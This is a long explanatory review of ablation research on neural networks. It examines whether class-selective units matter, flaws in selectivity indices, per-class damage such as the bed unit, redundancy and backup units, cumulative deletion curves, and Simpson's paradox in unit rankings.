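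Kanda and colleagues contrast this with the 2018 study, which found no relationship in later layers, and suggest that differences in the networks' design or training might be responsible. The two studies disagree mainly about fc6, because in fc7 selectivity accounts for no more than about 1% of the variation in damage, which is hard to distinguish in practice from no relationship. The fc7 correlations are statistically significant because there are 4,096 units, enough to distinguish even a very weak relationship from chance.

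Kanda and colleagues used 5,000 pictures, the five in each category on which the intact network did best. This choice weakens the experiment. Almost any change to the network looks harmful on pictures chosen for its success, so the typical deletion may do less harm on ordinary pictures. This bias doesn't explain why deleting selective units did less damage than deleting the others. But each category average comes from only five pictures, so a unit that happens to respond strongly to one of them can get a high selectivity index.

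A second problem is that selective units in these layers are often inactive. If a unit is either on or off, its sparseness is almost exactly the share of pictures for which it is off. A sparseness of 0.90, the median in both of AlexNet's layers, would mean that the unit is on for 10% of the pictures, and setting it to zero changes nothing for the other 90%. Deleting a unit that is on for half the pictures can affect five times as many pictures, whatever the unit responds to. Some of the negative correlation could therefore come from how often the units are active rather than what they are selective for.

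Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that the effect of deleting selective units depends on how active they are. For each class, they sorted the units of a layer into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for that class and their average activity, then deleted one group at a time. In all four ImageNet networks they tested, deleting the most selective and most active group did the most damage to recognition of the class. Deleting other highly selective groups often did much less. A simple correlation with selectivity would mix these strong and weak effects, because it averages over all selective units.

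Kanda and colleagues also examined which images benefited when deleting a unit lowered the overall loss. In AlexNet's fc6, 597 units with an above-median selectivity index had this effect. Deleting one of them typically caused a tiny rise in loss on the category to which it responded most and a tiny drop on the others. The selective units were therefore useful for their own category but slightly harmful to the other 999, which together count for far more in the average.

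Kanda and colleagues fixed the number of units at 1,000 and varied the proportion with an above-median selectivity index. Top-5 accuracy was highest with a mixture of more and less selective units, and lower with only one kind. Deleting units one at a time might suggest that the network would do best with only its less selective units, so results from single deletions don't necessarily hold for a large group, even for the same units in the same layer.

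### Faults in the index

Kanda and colleagues give an example of an unselective unit, with an index of 0.71, that responded nearly six times as strongly to its top category as to the average of the rest. They concede that "relatively non-selective" might be a better description. Almost every unit in these layers seems to score high on the index.

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, examined this problem in AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. The mean selectivity index was 0.49 in the last convolutional layer, 0.84 in fc6 and 0.85 in fc7. By this measure, the typical unit in the later layers is highly selective. This is hard to reconcile with Morcos and Barrett's description of selective neurons as a small minority.

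Gale and colleagues then recalculated the index for the class with the second-highest average. If a high score meant a unit was selective for one class, the second score should have been much lower. The means were 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83, almost the same as before. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

This happens because the index compares one class with the average of all the others, of which ImageNet has 999. Suppose a unit's average output is 1 for maypoles and chainsaws and 0.1 for everything else. Chainsaws barely raise the average of the other 999 classes, so the index for maypoles is 0.82. With ten classes, the same pattern would give 0.67, and with three it would give 0.29. An index from CIFAR-10 therefore isn't comparable with one from ImageNet.

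Gale and colleagues also tested the index on invented data for ten classes of 100 pictures each. A unit that responded to only one picture got an index of 1, the same as a perfect grandmother cell that responded to all 100 pictures in one class. Another unit responded strongly to every picture, but always 0.1 more strongly to those in one class. Its index was only 0.06, even though a threshold on its output would identify that class without error.

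They suggest that these faults may help explain why the 2018 study found no special importance in units with a high index. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't delete any units, and the mutual-information results count against it. The unit that responds to one picture has about 0.003 bits of mutual information, while the grandmother cell and the unit with an index of 0.06 both have the full 0.47 bits. Mutual information therefore separates the cases that the index mixes up, but it still predicted the damage from deletion poorly.

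Other measures have their own problems. Zhou and colleagues' method uses the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, so it can overlook the unit's weaker responses. For one fc6 unit, 95 of the 100 most activating pictures showed monarch butterflies, but the unit's most common response to a monarch butterfly was zero. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to VGG-16 and GoogLeNet units that earlier researchers had called object detectors. They found that the units failed to respond to many pictures of their supposed objects and responded to many pictures without them.

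Gale, Blything and colleagues also tried a very strict measure, the share of a class's pictures that activate a unit more than any picture from any other class. It averaged less than 0.25% in the hidden layers. A single picture from another class can greatly lower this score if it activates the unit strongly, so the measure understates the selectivity of units that separate the classes well but imperfectly. In the layer just before the final probabilities, one unit responded more to almost all goldfinch pictures than to most other pictures but scored only 8.4%.

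The same study also bears on DeepMind's original question, which was about neurons that are easy to interpret. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to produce 100 pictures that strongly activated each unit, and asked 333 people whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the answers were "yes" for only 3.1% of the units in fc6 and 4.3% in the last convolutional layer. When people agreed on an object in fc6, it matched the class with the highest index 19% of the time. In the convolutional layer it never did, though only about 11 units were involved. So experiments on selective units don't necessarily show whether interpretable units matter.

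Measures of selectivity also disagree in newer work. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) studied a VGG-16 network trained both to recognise faces and to categorise objects. They compared a deletion-based ranking of feature maps with four measures of how selective each map is for faces. The best match was a face selectivity index that, like the class selectivity index, compares average responses, but its correlation with the deletion ranking had an absolute value of only 0.29. The other three measures, which are based on statistical tests or on how far the responses to faces and other pictures overlap, agreed with one another but not with the deletion ranking.

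The measures also gave different estimates of how common selectivity is. The face selectivity index classified up to 20% of the outputs at individual positions within feature maps as selective for faces, while the other measures classified at most 3%. Lado and Dobs studied one category and one network design, and they call for tests on others.

The index's formula may need to change for newer networks. Many vision transformers use GELU, an activation function that can produce slightly negative outputs. If r is negative, the original index can exceed 1, and if m and r nearly cancel, it can become very large. *Feature contamination* (2024) measured selectivity in a vision transformer with a version that uses absolute values in the denominator and adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. This version also compares the top class with the average of all classes, including the top one,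 so its scores differ slightly from those in the 2018 study.

### Selectivity for features

All these indices measure selectivity for a class or category of object. Morcos and colleagues note that a class is a kind of abstract feature, so their findings might extend to features in general, but they didn't test this.

Selectivity for a feature and selectivity for a class differ most in early layers. A unit that responds only to vertical edges is very selective and easy to describe. But pictures of every class contain vertical edges, so its average output is similar across classes and its class selectivity index is close to zero. The unselective units whose deletion did so much damage in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network could include such edge and colour detectors. If so, the negative correlation there would be consistent with interpretable units being important. Checking this possibility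 would require measuring the units' selectivity for edges and colours.

Jumpei Ukita studied orientation selectivity in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018). A unit is orientation selective if it responds more strongly to lines or edges at one angle than at others. This is among the best-known properties of cells in the visual cortex.

*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compared ImageNet networks that had gone through standard training with "biomimetic" ones, whose training imitated the development of animal vision. The study deleted first-layer units in order of their sensitivity to colour, starting from either the least or the most sensitive, and then did the same for spatial frequency, which is how fine or coarse a pattern is. The choice of starting point made a bigger difference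 in the biomimetic networks. The relationship between a unit's selectivity for a feature and its importance can therefore depend on how the network was trained, even when the task is the same.

Results from language networks also suggest that selectivity for features and selectivity for classes may differ in importance. Leavitt and Morcos cite work from 2019 in which deleting units selective for linguistic features did more harm than deleting less selective ones. The pattern for image classes in the CIFAR-10 network was the opposite.

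## Measuring the damage class by class

Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with overall damage, an average that can hide heavy damage to a single class. If every class has the same number of test pictures, then

overall damage = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

where K is the number of classes and each d is the class damage, the fall in accuracy on the pictures of one class. Suppose deleting a unit costs one class 23 percentage points and doesn't affect the others. With the 365 classes of Places, overall accuracy falls by 23/365, or 0.06 points, compared with 2.3 points for CIFAR-10's ten classes.

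Ranking units by overall damage can also place a specialised unit below one that hardly matters to any class. A 20-point drop in accuracy on one Places class lowers overall accuracy by 0.055 points, while a 0.1-point drop on every class lowers it by 0.1 points. With 200 test pictures per class, the second drop is one extra mistake for every five classes.

Damage to particular classes is easy to see when there are only ten. In the small digit-reading network that Meyes and colleagues trained, deleting unit 19 in the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, and accuracy fell far more on the digit 1 than on any other. Misreading every picture of one digit would lower overall accuracy by roughly the same amount. Deleting unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with drops of more than 80 points each for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and about 30 each for 6 and 8. Meyes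 and colleagues conclude, in agreement with the DeepMind study, that unit 19 is easy to interpret but no more important than other units. This is true for overall accuracy, but unit 19 is especially important for reading 1s.

Averaging over a class can also hide differences within it. Deleting unit 20 mainly damaged recognition of the digits 1, 6 and 9, and most of the misread pictures of each digit resembled one another. The unit seems to matter for certain ways of writing a digit rather than for the whole class.

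### The bed unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba trained much larger networks, AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network, on ImageNet and on Places. They deleted one unit at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for every class.

The main example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. It responds most strongly to pictures of beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Overall, the network classified about 146 fewer of the 73,000 pictures correctly, including 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms, so two of the 365 classes contributed around half of the net loss.

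Similarly, deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points on the "waterfall" class and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet network, deleting a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mainly reduced accuracy for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These objects are not very similar, but they often have lettering on them, which would explain the result if the network uses lettering as evidence.

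For each unit, the researchers also recorded the maximum class damage, the largest fall in accuracy on any class. In the last convolutional layer of the Places network, more than half of the units had a maximum above 10 points, and the highest was 50. No deletion in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

They then chose a class and deleted several units from the last convolutional layer, each time picking the unit whose removal would lower accuracy on that class most. Averaged over all the classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 points after five deletions and more than 40 after ten. Deleting the same number of random units made a negligible difference. This comparison somewhat favors the chosen units. The study describes no separate set of pictures for choosing them, and a unit whose deletion happened to do unusual harm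 on the test pictures was more likely to be chosen. But that bias seems unlikely to account for a 40-point drop.

### Classes that gain accuracy

Deleting a unit often raises accuracy on a few classes. In an extreme case, Meyes and colleagues found that deleting unit 3 of their network's first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

Gains like this are possible because the network picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a picture of a hotel room scores 2.0 for "bedroom" and 1.8 for "hotel room", so the network gets it wrong. If a bed unit contributes 0.9 to the first score and 0.4 to the second, deleting it leaves 1.1 and 1.4, and the answer becomes correct. The unit helped the network recognize bedrooms but also led it to mistake some hotel rooms for bedrooms. Kanda and colleagues found this trade-off on a much smaller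 scale in AlexNet's selective units, as described earlier.

The gains in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* were slight, and the classes that gained had no obvious connection with what the unit responded to. The hotel room explanation predicts a connection, because the classes that gain should be close rivals of the damaged class. Many of the small gains may therefore be due to chance.

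*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out two consequences of these results. Gains on some classes can cancel losses on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged, and the class that suffers most isn't always the one for which the unit is selective. The second could happen if the network has plenty of other evidence for the class the unit is selective for. For example, deleting a bed detector that is selective for bedrooms might hurt accuracy more on youth hostels, because a bedroom might also have a wardrobe and a bedside lamp, while a youth hostel might have little besides its beds to identify it.

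### Does selectivity predict class damage?

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compares overall damage and maximum class damage with several properties of each unit in the AlexNet trained on Places. Removing more selective units tended to cause less overall damage, much as in the DeepMind study, but higher maximum class damage. A larger L1 norm of a unit's weights was correlated with more damage by both measures.

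Class selectivity was a better guide to a unit's maximum class damage than how closely the unit matched a visual concept, such as "bed" or "tree". The researchers attribute this to concept-matching units contributing to many classes, which is plausible, since trees appear in parks, forests, gardens and ski resorts.

The two sides disagree about how well selectivity predicts the damage. Zhou and his co-authors call it a "reasonably good" predictor. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, which Barrett and Morcos wrote with Jakob Macke, puts the size of the correlation at about 0.22 and calls it relatively weak. It adds that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant. With a correlation of 0.22, selectivity would account for only about 5% of the variation in the damage ranking, so "weak" seems the better word. Part of the correlation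 could also come from pooling all the layers.

In a second experiment, Zhou and his co-authors trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. Using the units in the last convolutional layer of three copies, they fitted a simple classifier to predict which class deleting a unit would damage most, based on the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On the units of the other two copies, the classifier was right 38.1% of the time. A version that used the units' match with visual concepts was right 38.7% of the time. A random guess would be right 0.27% of the time, but that baseline is too low if the same few classes are the most damaged for many units, because always guessing the most common one would then do better.

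The two results are compatible. The correlation shows that deleting a selective unit tends to do slightly more damage to some class than deleting an unselective one. In the second experiment, a unit's responses were quite informative about which class its deletion would hurt most.

### How large a drop can chance produce?

Maximum class damage is the largest of 365 or 1,000 measurements. Each is noisy because it comes from a fairly small number of pictures, so the largest tends to be too high.

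The network gives the same answers every time, so the noise comes from the choice of test pictures. Almost any change to a network turns some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a deletion does each to 3% of the pictures in every class, so that its true damage is zero everywhere. A class with n test pictures will still show an apparent gain or loss, with a standard deviation of

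√(0.06 / n)

On average, the largest of 365 draws from a bell curve is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. For the test sets in these studies, the calculation gives:

| Test set | Classes | Pictures per class | Standard deviation | Typical largest false drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, 200 per class | 365 | 200 | 1.7 points | 5 points |
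| Places, 100 per class | 365 | 100 | 2.4 points | 7 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 3.5 points | 11 points |

The 3% is an assumption, and with 1% the false drops would be a little over half as large. Even then, a maximum class damage of 10 points on ImageNet, or five pictures, could mean very little.

This objection doesn't undermine the result for the bed unit, because a drop of 23 points on 200 pictures is about 13 standard deviations, and the damaged classes are ones in which beds obviously matter. The claim that more than half of the units each lower some class's accuracy by over 10 points when deleted is a bit less secure. Ten points is nearly six standard deviations if the changed answers are spread evenly across classes, but they probably aren't, because some scenes are easy to confuse and the network's top scores are nearly tied on many of their pictures. If a deletion changes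 15% of a class's answers from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, the standard deviation for that class is 3.9 points, and a 10-point drop by chance is no longer remarkable.

One remedy is to use half of the pictures to find the most damaged class and the other half to measure its damage. A class that ranked first by luck will then show little damage on the second half.

Another approach is to compare each deletion with random ones on the same pictures, because the same noise affects both. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this for groups of units with strong connections or correlated outputs. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, so a group with no special role would have a one in twenty chance of ranking first. They also corrected for the number of tests. Important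 groups turned up more often than chance would predict. Units in the same group also tended to respond to the same features of pictures, but they were no more similar than random units in which classes they responded to. So grouping units by their connections or correlations doesn't appear to divide a network by class.

### Rotating the units

Zhou and his co-authors had a control that is relevant to the noise, although they designed it to test whether deleting any direction in a layer would do the same kind of damage as deleting a unit. A direction is a weighted combination of units.

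They applied a random rotation to the outputs of a whole layer, which replaces the units with an equal number of random directions. They then set the output along one of these directions to zero and rotated back. Rotating back without setting anything to zero recovers the original outputs exactly, so the rotation itself causes no damage.

An example with two units shows the difference between deleting a unit and deleting a direction that mixes units. Suppose the first unit outputs 1 for a bed and the second outputs 1 for snow, so that a bedroom gives (1, 0) and a ski slope gives (0, 1). Deleting the first unit turns the bedroom into (0, 0) and does not change the ski slope. If we instead rotate by 45 degrees, delete the direction that adds the two units with equal weights, and rotate back, the bedroom becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the ski slope becomes (−0.5, 0.5), so each loses half of its own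 signal. In a layer with hundreds of units, deleting a random direction removes a small part of nearly every signal, so it should rarely ruin a single class.

The results were consistent with this. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and in the last group of layers in the residual network, units had higher maximum class damage than random directions. Deleting units also did more overall damage, but the difference was so small that the researchers had to magnify the plot's scale 1,000 times to make it visible.

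Chance also inflates the maximum for random directions, because the number of classes and the test pictures are the same. If the class damage from units were only noise, the two sets of results should have been similar. The control is therefore good evidence that units as a whole do specialised damage. It doesn't show which units do, because it compares all the units in a layer with all the random directions.

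The comparison also doesn't control for how many answers each deletion changes. A rotation keeps the sum of the squared outputs the same, so it equalizes only the average amount that the deletions remove. If deleting a unit changes more answers than deleting a random direction, chance alone would give the unit a higher maximum. A stricter control would match the number of changed answers.

### Batch normalisation and dropout

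The damage to each class also depends on the network's training. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compares the original AlexNet for Places with two variants. One has batch normalisation in all five convolutional layers and about the same accuracy as the original. The other applies 50% dropout to the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, and its accuracy is 2% lower.

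Batch normalisation reduced the maximum class damage in all the convolutional layers, which fits the DeepMind study's finding that the method makes units less selective. Dropout reduced the damage much more in the layer where the researchers applied it. If the only evidence for a waterfall is in one feature map, the network loses it whenever dropout removes that map, which is half the time, so training spreads the evidence over several maps. The layer also had far fewer units that matched a visual concept. But maximum class damage rose in the layer before, which had no dropout, so some of the specialisation seems to have moved there.

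In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) saw a related effect in a network that classifies faces by gender. Dropout on the filters reduced the damage from deleting the most important ones, but deleting the top 30 still ruined the network's performance.

### A few units for each class

In their later study of a VGG-16 network that classifies Places scenes, Bau and colleagues used separate pictures to choose units and to test them. They deleted each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked them by the damage to one class on the training pictures. Then they deleted the top units together and measured the damage on 100 held-out pictures per class. Deleting a unit that had ranked high by luck would do no special damage on the held-out pictures.

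They measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others, with both sides counting equally. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" scores 50%. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Units deleted | Ski resort against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
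| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting them removed more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and deleting 20 removed nearly all of it. Bau and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes. Deleting the 20 most important units for a class lowered its score to 53.0% on average.

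The small fall in accuracy over all classes, from 53.3% to 52.6%, is a net loss of about 256 correct classifications. Only 100 of the 36,500 pictures show ski resorts, so more than half of the net loss must have been on other scenes. Of the 365 classes, the 20 units matter most for ski resorts, but the network also uses them for other classes. Detecting snow and trees would be useful for recognizing many outdoor scenes.

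Keeping only the 20 most important units gives a surprisingly high score of 77.7%, and the average loss over all classes was similarly small, at 3.6%. But telling ski resorts from other scenes is much easier than naming the right scene out of 365, a task in which the same reduced network was right about only 2.1% of pictures. It might score 77.7% by recognising most ski resorts while also mistaking many other scenes for them. The result shows that much of the evidence for ski resorts passes through those 20 units, but not that the network can classify ski resorts properly without the other 492.

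Bau and colleagues then asked how interpretable the important units were. For each unit, they counted the classes for which it was among the four most important. Units that were important to many classes matched visual concepts better than units that were important to one class or none. A snow detector, for example, is easy to describe and useful for several classes, although snow isn't a class itself.

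Adversarial attacks provide some independent support for the ranking. These attacks make changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice but cause the network to give a chosen wrong answer. When Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those the deletions had identified as important to the original class and the false one.

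Ghorbani and Zou got a similar result on ImageNet with Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 filters. They scored each filter by its average effect when deleted along with varying sets of others, and set deleted filters to their mean output instead of zero. For each of the four classes they reported (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), deleting the 40 highest-scoring filters severely reduced the network's ability to recognise that class but left overall accuracy intact. Accuracy on carousels fell to 20% after ten deletions and 8% after twenty. These figures are rough because each class had only about 25 test pictures, but at 8% the network recognised only about two of the carousels.

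Before choosing the filters for a class, Ghorbani and Zou excluded from selection the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. These were the filters whose deletion was most likely to damage every class, so it is less informative that overall accuracy survived. Their results show that class-specific filters exist, but not that a class depends only on them. An important filter for zebras responds to diagonal stripes, as one might expect. An important one for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, presumably because dumbbells often appear with someone lifting them.

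Researchers now also measure class damage outside image classification. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) does this for a general-purpose audio model. Deactivating 22 neurons specific to angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Deactivating random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

### How both results can hold

DeepMind's finding and the replies to it are mostly compatible. Zhou and his co-authors confirmed it for overall accuracy, then found heavy damage to particular classes. When a network has hundreds of classes, deleting a unit can easily damage one class heavily while barely changing overall accuracy. Deleting the bed unit, for example, lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, even though the unit is important for recognising bedrooms.

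Averaging can't explain all of the 2018 study's results, however. Two of its three networks had only ten classes, so a deletion that lowered accuracy on one class by 20 points would lower overall accuracy by 2 points, which would stand out because most single deletions do very little. Yet deleting many of the highly selective units in the digit network had little effect, and selectivity had no relationship with damage in the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Many of these units probably weren't crucial even to the class they responded to most, perhaps because other units carried the same information. Morcos and colleagues didn't report the damage to each class, so their results can't settle this.

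## Deleting units in groups

A unit can look unimportant when deleted on its own if other units carry the same information. In the toy network with units A, A′ and B, deleting either A or A′ changes no answers. Deleting both lowers the cat picture's cat score from 1.8 to 0, which is below its dog score of 0.8, so the network labels the cat a dog. The joint deletion therefore causes an error on one picture in three, even though the errors from the two single deletions add up to zero.

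An experimenter can get some warning of this from the loss. Deleting A or A′ alone raises the loss on the cat picture by 0.45, and deleting both raises it by 1.09. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would have no reason to examine the pair.

### Copies, bypasses and backups

Dropout encourages networks to keep exact copies of units, like A and A′. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network needs only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training. They trained digit-classification networks with 10%, 20% and 30% dropout, and found that these lost very little training accuracy as long as the share of deleted units stayed below the dropout rate.

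A residual connection can also hide a unit's importance. If the experimenter deletes units in the block that the connection bypasses, the later layers still receive the block's input, which may contain most of the information they use.

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, suggest that this happened in DETR, a transformer that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. They set a random half of the self-attention weights in every decoder block to zero. The boxes were almost as accurate as before, and the naming improved slightly. They think the residual connections already supply the next component with enough information. This is plausible, but the result would be the same if the decoder's self-attention did nothing useful. Doing the same to the encoder's self-attention lowered the score for naming objects by 29 points.

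Later layers can also compensate for a deletion, even though their weights stay fixed. Suppose units P and R both output 1 for cats and 0 otherwise. P adds to the cat score directly. R feeds only a later unit, Q, which outputs max(0, R − P) and also adds to the cat score. In the intact network, Q outputs 0 for every picture, so it looks like a dead unit, and deleting it alone doesn't change the cat score. But if the experimenter deletes P, Q outputs 1 for cats and the cat score stays the same.

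*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured backups of this kind in GPT-2 small by deleting attention heads, which move information between words. The task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Deleting the three main heads for the task lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.28, from 2.57. Deleting the backup heads as well lowered it by 1.30, while the drops from deleting each of the eleven heads alone add up to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the drop from deleting all the heads together was close to the sum of the individual drops.

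### Pairs of units

Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy by deleting pairs of units from the first hidden layer of their digit network. If deleting both units did more damage than the two single deletions added together, they took this as a sign of redundancy. The excess was largest for units 4 and 16. Deleting units 12 and 19 together made the network misread more than half of the 6s that it still read correctly after either single deletion. Deleting a pair could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the single deletions. Accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 3.14 points without unit 5 and by 0.45 points without unit 10, but by 5.16 points without both.

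However, this test can't distinguish copies from separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a cat picture's cat score is 1.0 ahead of the next class, and one unit adds 0.6 to the cat score for whiskers while another adds 0.6 for pointed ears. The network still classifies the picture as a cat if only one of the units is deleted, but not if both are. Because of the initial lead, deleting both does more damage than the sum of deleting each alone, even though whiskers and ears are different information. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids part of this problem by measuring the lead instead of the number of right answers.

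Deleting units together can also do less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. In the revised version of their paper, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) give an example with two classes and two units that each output 0 or 1. A picture belongs to one class if the outputs match and to the other if they differ. Neither unit alone has any mutual information with the class, but together they identify it perfectly, which the paper calls synergy. Deleting either unit reduces accuracy to chance, and deleting the other as well does no further harm. Ranking units by mutual information would put both at the bottom, even though the network needs both to classify the pictures.

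Testing every combination is possible only for a handful of units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 combinations of six units that help a language model use "an" before a vowel, after switching off almost all the other units of the same kind in the same layers. It measured the change in the model's output probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 if they don't change. Deleting any one unit gave a value between 0.06 and 0.07. Deleting a particular pair gave 0.65, and deleting a third unit as well gave 2.20. Not every group has this redundancy. In another group, which copies earlier text, deleting a single unit raised the value from 0.05 to 7.37.

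A layer with 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three, so in a large network the experimenter has to choose which groups to delete. Meyes and colleagues chose filters with similar weights in VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet network, because these are the most likely to be copies of each other. Increasing the deleted share of a layer from 10% to 25% did much more damage in some layers, but hardly any more in one late layer. They suggest that other filters or layers contain the same information as the deleted filters.

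They also deleted 25% of the filters in each of the two most sensitive layers and retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was less than one percentage point below its original level. Because of the retraining, this result isn't evidence that the intact network contained spare copies of the deleted filters.

### Drawing a deletion curve

Cumulative deletion tests a series of growing groups without trying every combination:

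1. Put the units in an order, which can be random, by selectivity or by the damage each does when deleted alone.
2. Delete the first unit and measure the accuracy on the test pictures.
3. Leave that unit deleted, delete the next one and measure again.
4. Continue until every unit in the order is gone, and plot accuracy against the number deleted.
5. Repeat with other random orders and with networks trained from other starting weights, and average the curves.

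In the toy network, A and A′ have a class selectivity index of 0.80 and B has one of 0.23. The number of pictures the network classifies correctly falls as follows:

| Order | None deleted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most selective first: A, A′, B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Least selective first: B, A, A′ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With all three units deleted, the network calls every picture a car, so it still gets one right. The curve falls sooner when B is deleted first, which suggests that the less selective unit matters more. But the curve for the selective units also shows that the network gets the cat wrong once both A and A′ are deleted, which deleting either unit alone doesn't reveal.

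A random order is the usual baseline. If deleting the most selective units first does more damage than deleting units at random, and deleting the least selective first does less, selectivity is a useful guide to importance. A single random order could do unusually high or low damage, so Morcos and colleagues, who used their curves mainly to study memorisation, averaged them over ten random orders.

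Ordering units by damage can take a lot of computation. The experimenter can rank the units once, from single deletions, but A′ would still be ranked as harmless to delete even after A has gone. The experimenter can instead measure every remaining unit again after each deletion, as Zhou and his co-authors did when they looked for the units that matter most to one class. For a layer of 512 units, a complete order takes 512 passes over the test pictures with the first method and 131,328 with the second.

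### Ranking across a network and within a layer

Amjad and colleagues used cumulative deletion because deleting a single unit from a network with many spare units often has a negligible effect. Their networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and their network for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. They averaged each result over 50 trained networks for the first two datasets and 35 for CIFAR-10.

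They recorded only whether each unit was on or off for a picture. From this they calculated its mutual information with the class and a second score, KL selectivity, which is the highest value over all classes c of

Σₜ P(t | c) log₂ (P(t | c) / P(t))

where t is "on" or "off", P(t) is how often the unit is in that state over all pictures, and P(t | c) is how often it is in that state for class c. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for every cat and nothing else scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a unit that is on for exactly five classes scores 1 bit. Their mutual information is 0.47 bits and 1 bit, so the two scores rank these units in opposite orders.

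Amjad and colleagues first ranked all the units in a network together. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST, deleting the units with the lowest mutual information did more damage than deleting units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout. Deleting the units with the lowest KL selectivity did slightly less damage than random deletion, but this advantage disappeared on FashionMNIST. So a high score was at best a weak sign of importance, much as the DeepMind study had found.

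Ranking the units within each layer gave a different result. In ReLU networks, deleting the units with high mutual information or KL selectivity generally did more damage than random deletion, and deleting those with low scores did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, where deleting the units with low KL selectivity also did more damage than random deletion. The results were inconclusive for networks with batch normalisation and for those with sigmoid units, whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1.

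Some of the curves also show how many units a layer needs. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, deleting about 70 of the 250 units destroyed the network's ability to classify, while deleting all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, Amjad and colleagues had to delete the 250 highest-scoring units to destroy it, although keeping 100 of those was enough for full accuracy. The fourth layer therefore had a lot of redundancy.

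### Simpson's paradox

A relationship that holds within each of several groups can disappear or reverse when one combines them. This is Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues use it to explain why their two rankings disagree. An invented network with three units in each of two layers shows how it works:

| Layer | Selectivity of its three units | Damage from deleting each, in points |
|---|---|---|
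| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 10, 12, 14 |
| Second | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, deleting a more selective unit does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Over all six units it is −0.54, because the second layer's units are all more selective than the first layer's, and deleting any of them does less damage. Someone who deleted the three least selective units in the network would delete the whole first layer and might conclude that unselective units are the important ones.

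The MNIST networks showed a similar pattern. First-layer units had less mutual information than second-layer units, which depended on the general features the first layer extracted. With dropout, most first-layer units scored lower than any second-layer unit, so starting with the lowest-scoring units meant deleting almost only first-layer units. Accuracy fell especially fast as the number of deleted units approached the size of that layer.

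Amjad and colleagues think the second layer tolerated deletion because many of its units were redundant. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* reports the opposite pattern, with mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly synergy in the last. That study measured the information in groups of units directly, whereas Amjad and colleagues inferred redundancy from deletion curves and the scores of single units. Two units can contain the same information even if the next layer uses only one, so the two methods can disagree.

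### Comparison with the DeepMind study

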